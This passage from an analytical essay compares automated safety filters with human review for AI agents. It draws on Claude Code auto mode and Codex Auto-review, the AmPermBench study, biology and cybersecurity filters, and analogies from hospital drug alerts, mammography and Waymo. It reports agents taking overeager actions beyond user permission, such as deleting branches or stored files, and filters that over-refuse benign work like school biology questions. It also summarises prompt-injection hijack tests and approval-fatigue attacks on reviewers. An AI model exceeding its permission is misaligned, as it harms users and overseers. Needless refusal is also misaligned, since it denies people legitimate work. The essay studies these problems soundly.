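If one in 1,000 checked actions is harmful, the second stage would remove about 810 false refusals per 10,000 actions and let through about one more harmful action. It is therefore worth using unless a miss is more than about 800 times as bad as a false refusal. It would also raise the share of blocks that are correct from about 1% to 17%.

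The second stage also seems to make the filter better at distinguishing actions it should block from those it should allow. On the discrimination measure that Liu and colleagues applied to agents, the filter's score for overeager actions rises from about 2.9 after the first stage to 3.6 after both. A looser threshold alone would not have changed the score.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had given permission. Anthropic says it has found no change to the instructions that would fix this without doing more harm than good. It considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

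OpenAI's figures for Codex are similar. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on a sample of requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right, it wrongly refused about 0.9% of harmless requests. It also missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions. These artificial cases may be easier to recognize than the 52 real ones in Anthropic's test, so the result doesn't show that Auto-review is the better filter.

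### Why a block often costs only one retry

If every false refusal ended the session, 87% of sessions with 500 checked actions would end early. Claude Code instead tells the agent why it refused an action and lets it try a safer way, so the agent keeps its work and loses only the time spent retrying. According to Anthropic's manual, the reason given is now usually just the name of the rule that the action matched, so the agent may have to work out what would be acceptable.

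In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found another route after four of seven denials. If Claude Code recovered from false refusals at that rate, 42% of the 500-action sessions would need no help from the user, compared with 13% if it never recovered.

The user can also clear many blocks by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, to let the agent overwrite a branch's history on the server, the user has to name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user says.

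After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. False refusals alone would produce 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions at a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, or after about 235 at a rate of 8.5%.

An agent that retries after a false refusal often proposes something similar, which the classifier may block for the same mistaken reason. Three false refusals in a row can therefore be more likely than if each had an independent 0.4% chance. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about a company's systems. By default, it treats only the working folder and the remote copies already linked to it as trusted. An administrator can reduce false refusals by listing other trusted servers and services, without loosening the classifier's threshold.

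In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve anything. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. The current version keeps the action blocked but lets the agent continue. This saves the rest of an overnight job, but the agent may continue without a step the result depends on.

### Later figures from customers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and manual approval. The comparison used sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of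 the manually approved ones.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares of all sessions could differ considerably. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, serious harm would be equally common in both. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users who follow this advice do their riskiest work under manual approval. That could explain part of the gap even if the two modes were equally safe.

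Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of this increase may come from fewer interruptions, but the most active programmers may also have been the first to adopt auto mode. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful they were.

At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode to stop its engineers from bypassing permission checks, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one denial. This figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false refusals, so it shows neither that the filter is useful nor that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks, although Anthropic presents it as evidence of both. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, sessions with about 26 checked actions each would produce the same 10% even if no agent attempted anything harmful.

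Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, did some of the testing with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. Of the attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a new false-refusal rate alongside this result, so the improvement may have come partly from a stricter threshold.

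Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through instructions planted in what they read. None succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the filter's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no filter. The benefit was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI released a new version shortly after the tests.

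Anthropic commissioned that evaluation and published it with the customer figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It was judging its own product, so it had a clear interest in the result. Its controlled study of 1,053 paid testers avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode, but the setting was artificial.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks designed to make permission hard to judge. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they identify the target, how many items they might cover and how much is at stake. For each request, a fixed rule determines which items the user has authorized the agent to change.

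The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had permitted. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142, or 81% (margin of error 74% to 87%). It wrongly refused 22 of the other 111 actions, which were harmless, or 19.8%.

Auto mode therefore blocked 19% of the harmful actions and 20% of the harmless ones. On this test as a whole, it was no more likely to block a harmful action than a harmless one.

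The classifier did not check every action, which explains part of the gap between this result and Anthropic's 17%. Auto mode exempted 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits inside the project folder, and 51 of those were harmful. Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful ones and falsely refused 32% of the harmless ones. Leaving out the exempt actions lowers the miss rate by only about 11 percentage points and raises the false-refusal rate.

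Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic took its harmful actions from ordinary work, where many are easy to recognize. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so a harmful command could look almost exactly like a harmless one. They stress that their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

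The results also differ greatly from task to task.

| Task | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions falsely refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 (53%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 (75%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Removing stored files | 78 of 84 (93%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

In the job-cancellation task, auto mode blocked 47% of the harmful actions and 11% of the harmless ones, so it distinguished between them. The file-removal task contributed over two-thirds of all misses, so the total depends on the mix of tasks. More than half of the false refusals came from restarting services, where the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and each new block added to the count.

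The filter was stricter when the stakes were higher, but no more accurate. For low-impact targets, it missed 88% of harmful actions and falsely refused 9% of harmless ones. For high-impact targets, such as live services, it missed 75% and falsely refused 35%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a high-risk action instead of denying it. That would turn some false refusals into short delays, but it would interrupt users more often.

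The number of tasks the agent completed safely rose only slightly with the filter, from 38 to 42 of 128. Each request ran only once in each mode, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

AmPermBench is a small, artificial test of one agent. A language model judged the actions and agreed with a human reviewer on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The results also date from April 2026. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model by default and given it more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes. In March, the default rules treated pushing code directly to a project's main branch as risky, but they now generally allow it. The 17% and 81% figures may therefore not describe the current version.

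A company's error rates will depend on how much of its work resembles AmPermBench. If a quarter of the harmful actions its agents propose are as ambiguous as those in the benchmark and the rest resemble Anthropic's 52 cases, the filter would miss about 33% of the harmful actions overall. If only 1% of the harmless actions are that ambiguous, the false-refusal rate would rise from 0.4% to about 0.6%, and the users who do the ambiguous work would get a third of the false refusals.

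### Filters for biology and cybersecurity

Some filters check users' requests and a model's answers instead of an agent's actions. The possible loss can be far larger, because a capable model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Chow's rule then sets a very low harm threshold, even though this causes many false refusals.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. The blocking mostly affected biologists, while people in other fields got most of the benefit of the earlier release.

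In many cases when a filter blocks the stronger model, a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The user then loses only the difference between the two models' answers. That loss may be negligible for a question about a blood test, but considerable for a research problem that only the stronger model can solve.

In a small independent test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the original filter blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The test used 15 questions from each of eight subjects. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

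| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, and 15 questions are too few to show that the filter was stricter on school biology than on virology. But the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test used Claude Code, which returned an error when a question was blocked and did not switch to a weaker model, so a single biology question could have halted a larger automated job.

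In August, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, and fallbacks on biology queries fell by about 85% in its tests. If the original filter blocked nearly every biology query, about 15% would still fall back. Some of those are requests that Anthropic means to block, so 15% is not a false-refusal rate. The filter improved mainly at distinguishing everyday questions about health and schoolwork from sensitive research.

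Professional biologists gained much less. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Much of the blocked work is beneficial. Researchers who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from studying toxic components of snake venom.

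False-refusal rates are hard to compare when filters block harmless requests on restricted topics. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive if the request falls outside the topics it means to restrict. Blocking a vaccine researcher's question about a virus on a restricted topic is intended, so it doesn't count as a false positive, even though the researcher would have done no harm. A company can therefore report very few false positives while its filter stops legitimate researchers from using its AI for much of their work.

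The cybersecurity filter has the same problem. Anthropic divides requests into four groups.

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defenses by trying to break in | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing a network's public services | Allow many, block a large fraction |
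| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code | Allow |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An updated filter, released at the end of June, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign.

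Within two days of the launch, Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo had noticed the effect of the wide margin. He told TechCrunch that asking Fable to "write secure code" was enough to send the request to a weaker model, as relayed by The Context (2026). A programmer who follows good practice and mentions security could get worse help than one who doesn't. This is a single account, and it doesn't show how often such requests failed.

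A company can also close a user's account, which harms the user far more than blocking a request. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, describes a scientist who sought help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant harm, but it closed the accounts because the work was sensitive and the users had tried to conceal what they were doing.

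### Different thresholds for vetted users

A filter based only on the request cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. Several programs now check who the user is, which can separate the two.

This follows from Chow's rule. Suppose answering a certain kind of request gains 1 if the user is honest and loses 9,999 if the user does harm, while blocking it loses 0.2. The model should then answer only if the chance of harm is below 0.00012. If one in 1,000 members of the public who make this request would misuse the answer, the filter should block it, but it should allow the request from vetted users if vetting reduces that share to one in 100,000. The acceptable risk is the same for both groups, but a filter that ignores who is asking needs a looser setting for vetted users to reach the right decision.

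Vetting may not be enough for the most dangerous requests. If harm caused a loss of 999,999 in the same example, the limit would be 0.0000012, and even a vetted user would be too risky.

By 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its filters. According to its safeguards report from that year, Anthropic vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organization was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. Information security matters here because an attacker who takes over a vetted account also gets its looser filter.

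The Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology filters, and the Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. Users without approval can still ask Anthropic's generally available models to review code for weaknesses or find vulnerabilities in their own software, but the filters may interrupt tasks such as analyzing malware.

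The cybersecurity program has three tiers. Individuals can apply for the most widely available one. The other two are for customers on Enterprise and API plans, and one covers up to 75 approved users and the other up to 25. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion and attacks meant to cause physical damage.

Vetting takes time, and it probably suits an established laboratory better than a student or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them. Approval doesn't remove every false refusal. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block security work their tier allows.

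## How human review performs in experiments and at work

A filter that misses 17% of harmful actions can still be an improvement if the people it replaces would miss more. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that gave people and its classifier the same test.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a project created only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

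The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

The testers had little reason to care what happened to the project, since they lost nothing by approving a command that wiped practice code. An engineer working on a company's live database would probably read more carefully. But the test was easy in some ways, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated. Even if real users stopped four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would stop only 54%.

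The decline over a session is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command just as often at the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall.

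The study used only clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how people compare with the classifier when the danger depends on what the user meant. The classifier did far worse on such commands in Ji and colleagues' test. The user has an advantage with these commands because they know what they meant, such as which branches they wanted to delete.

### What approval rates show

In everyday use, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to figures Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% according to its August figures. Anthropic takes these high rates as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

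A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are fatigued. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions. The model that reviews requests for OpenAI's Codex approved 99% in the company's snapshot, and fatigue does not explain that rate. Similarly, a 3% refusal rate does not show whether a user is refusing the prompts that should be refused or refusing at random.

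The ways users avoid the permission prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had made the rule broad enough to allow practically any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely. Much of the work in Claude Code therefore had no careful human review for a filter to replace.

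To find out whether reviewers really check what they approve, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that companies record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that contain a serious mistake. The software blocks these proposals before they take effect. A company could run this test on its own engineers in their own projects, which would remove the main weakness of Anthropic's experiment.

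Attackers can also exploit reviewers who approve actions without paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US government consulted them. It adds that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

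### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan describes the work in words the user can judge, and the user sees it before the agent has done anything, so asking for changes is easy.

Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, because a user may prefer another approach. The 39% therefore shows that people read plans, but not that they notice the risks in them. Some risks also don't appear in the plan. For example, a plan to "delete branches older than a year" may look sensible, but the agent's search pattern could also match a branch that a live service depends on.

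*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a filter that sends a person five requests can be safer than one that sends 300, because a person who has approved hundreds of routine actions will approve the harmful one too. A rough calculation from the rates in Anthropic's experiment suggests that the person stops the harmful action about 5% of the time if it comes late among 300 requests. If a filter sends only five requests, and these include the harmful action 90% of the time, the person stops it about 15% of the time. This is still low because even a fresh reviewer approves about five in six dangerous commands.

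An independent experiment gives less support to the idea. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on the ten that a model referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

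| | Approve every action | Model passes some on | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who received 10 requests spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who received 18, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out that sending fewer requests would help over a long day.

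The standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules instead of committing to a decision in advance. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. A person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A user might welcome some of the unrequested actions. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was traveling. The decisions had no real consequences, and Yan recruited some of the standing-rule group later, without random assignment. Still, each request described the action and its consequences in plain language, which may help a reviewer more than a shorter queue does.

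### Watching and stepping in

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, and that a law requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

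Only some of the interruptions were meant to correct the agent. Users gave missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who quit early, or may take on harder work that needs more guidance.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, reports that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts, once the agent had finished a turn. Correcting the agent afterward works well for code that it can rewrite, but is too late if it has deleted a database or emailed a customer.

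People are also less involved in complex tasks, where they would need to understand the most. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

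### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have used a similar check for more than two decades. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts.

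Experts who checked the records judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The figure was at least 63% for allergy alerts and ranged from 0% to 95% for alerts about drug combinations. Doctors most often justified an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

Even alerts with the highest severity rating can be mostly unhelpful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of the 38,409 "very severe" warnings about drug combinations that its software produced between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of blood thinners accounted for half of all the alerts, so refining a single rule might have prevented many interruptions.

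The pharmacists' check was still useful. If the same 3.2% applied to all of the roughly 33,900 overrides, about 1,100 prescriptions needed a change that the doctor hadn't made after seeing the alert. Doctors accepted 79% of the pharmacists' recommendations.

False alarms may also weaken the response to true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can come to override alerts automatically and overlook some that could have prevented harm. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a British study by Slight and colleagues found that nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and the alerts may not be the cause, because busier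 wards may have both more alerts and more distracted staff.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

Breast screening offers the best evidence that software can direct human attention well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists in screening programs read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. In many programs, two radiologists read every image.

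The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains.

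With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. If women normally had two readings before, a 44% cut means only about one woman in eight had a second reading.

The trial's final results, published in January 2026, include the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one, a measure of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard because the data were compatible with at most an 18% increase. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers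 with AI support and 73.8% with double reading, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The AI never cleared an image alone, and a person read even the low-risk cases once. In a Norwegian study of the AI version that MASAI used, about 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a score below 10. A filter that cleared every case scoring below 10 without a human reading would have missed those cancers. MASAI supports using a risk score to decide how much human attention a case gets, but it didn't test removing people from low-risk cases. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the scores and how much from the marks on the images.

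Software agents are a harder case than mammography in at least one respect, because their tools change and attackers study their filters. Mammograms look much the same from year to year, and screening does not involve anyone trying to fool the AI.

Radiologists can also raise more false alarms as a morning goes on. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of normal cases early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, let more danger through as they went on, so a tiring reviewer can make a system less useful as well as less safe.

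### Driverless cars that ask for help

A driverless taxi that stops to ask a question may block the road until somebody answers. Waymo, the largest operator of such taxis in the US, employs remote assistants who answer specific questions from the car's software but don't drive the car. The software can use their advice or reject it, according to a company letter that Futurism quotes.

Waymo said that, as of February 17, 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. Each assistant therefore covered about 43 cars and 34 rides per hour. If every ride led to one question that took a minute, the assistants would be busy a little over half the time. But 70 people can help at most 70 cars at once, or 2.3% of the fleet.

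On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog formed. In a passage quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo acknowledged that slow responses had in some cases added to the congestion.

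The cars' caution made the situation worse, because a car waiting in a junction for permission obstructs other traffic. The Stanford commentary notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so the assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car's question separately can't easily do that. A company with hundreds of AI agents waiting on one another could have the same problem.

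Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and sent them back to their depots in waves. It then changed the software so that the cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reports. Keeping enough human assistants for a citywide power cut would have left most of them idle on ordinary days. The cars had also crossed thousands of dark signals, which gave Waymo some evidence that they could manage without asking for help. An agent in a situation that is new to everyone has no such record to justify deferring less often.

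Politicians have focused on who the assistants are and how quickly they can respond. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent seven companies 14 questions, including some about the assistants' qualifications and the connection delay between them and the cars. Only Waymo used staff overseas, with about half of its assistants in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey then asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry's practices.

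### When the reviewer knows less than the agent

Waymo's assistants all hold a driver's license, so they can judge a junction, but a person who reviews an agent's code or research may understand the work less well than the agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the reviewer has to assess each step as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and everything it has done so far.

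Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve the result. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Those experiments predate today's agents, but more recent studies of people checking agents' work have also been discouraging.

In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. One program, for example, was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges but ignored the refunds. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent for as long as they liked. They fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

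Most participants checked the code, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but looked at a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence of the defect, such as a wrong total, but in five of those they didn't realize what it meant.

Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, which suggests that learning to delegate work to an agent doesn't teach people to check it.

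Participants became more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first solutions had failed. Feedback on missed errors may therefore help more than reminders to pay attention.

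A clearer display of an agent's work may not be enough to make human review more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a web-browsing agent in three experiments with 12 people each. In the first, participants worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

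Subject experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At these rates, if only one assessment in 100 were wrong, about 4% of the experts' objections would be justified. Human reviewers, like automatic filters, can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

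The problem may grow as AI does more advanced work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges, so the mistakes that survive training are the ones people don't spot. Reviewers also have more work to get through. This is a plausible prediction about how errors will be distributed, but it doesn't measure how many get past reviewers.

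### What people add to a machine check

One reason to keep people involved is that someone has to be responsible for the outcome. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for oversight of high-risk systems by people who can detect and deal with anomalies. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes review in name only once the volume of work persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. The reviewer then takes the blame for decisions they had no time to make, and users are no safer.

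People could also catch what a machine misses if the two make different mistakes. Anthropic's experiment can test this because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so having a person check everything it allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

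Letting people overrule the classifier could do much more damage. If every blocked command had gone to a person who approved as readily as the testers did, another 800 dangerous commands would have run. A warning from the classifier should make people more careful than an ordinary prompt does, but the way doctors respond to "very severe" alerts suggests that a warning label isn't enough. Specific evidence seems to work better, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily recognized a defect when a test failed and a comment explained why.

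AI systems also share blind spots with each other. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Different systems can still catch errors that others miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also increase as a company combined more systems.

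AI reviewers can also do checks that people rarely have time for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several praised the AI for examining the papers' code and finding problems the human reviewers had missed. This favors having a machine check first, at least for errors a reviewer can find by patiently working through the material.

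People have a clearer advantage when the decision depends on something only they know, such as whether they gave permission. Permission was the issue in most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined. The user can settle that if the question states what the action would affect, as in "Do you want to delete these four branches, which two colleagues used last week?" If the prompt shows only the command, the user has to work out its effects first.

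Careful review takes time, so it can cover only a few decisions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent about five minutes longer on tasks when they caught the hidden defect than when they missed it. At five extra minutes per action, reviewing all 500 checked actions in a long session would take about 42 hours, while reviewing five would take 25 minutes. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. A company that follows this advice relies on its filter to identify those actions correctly.
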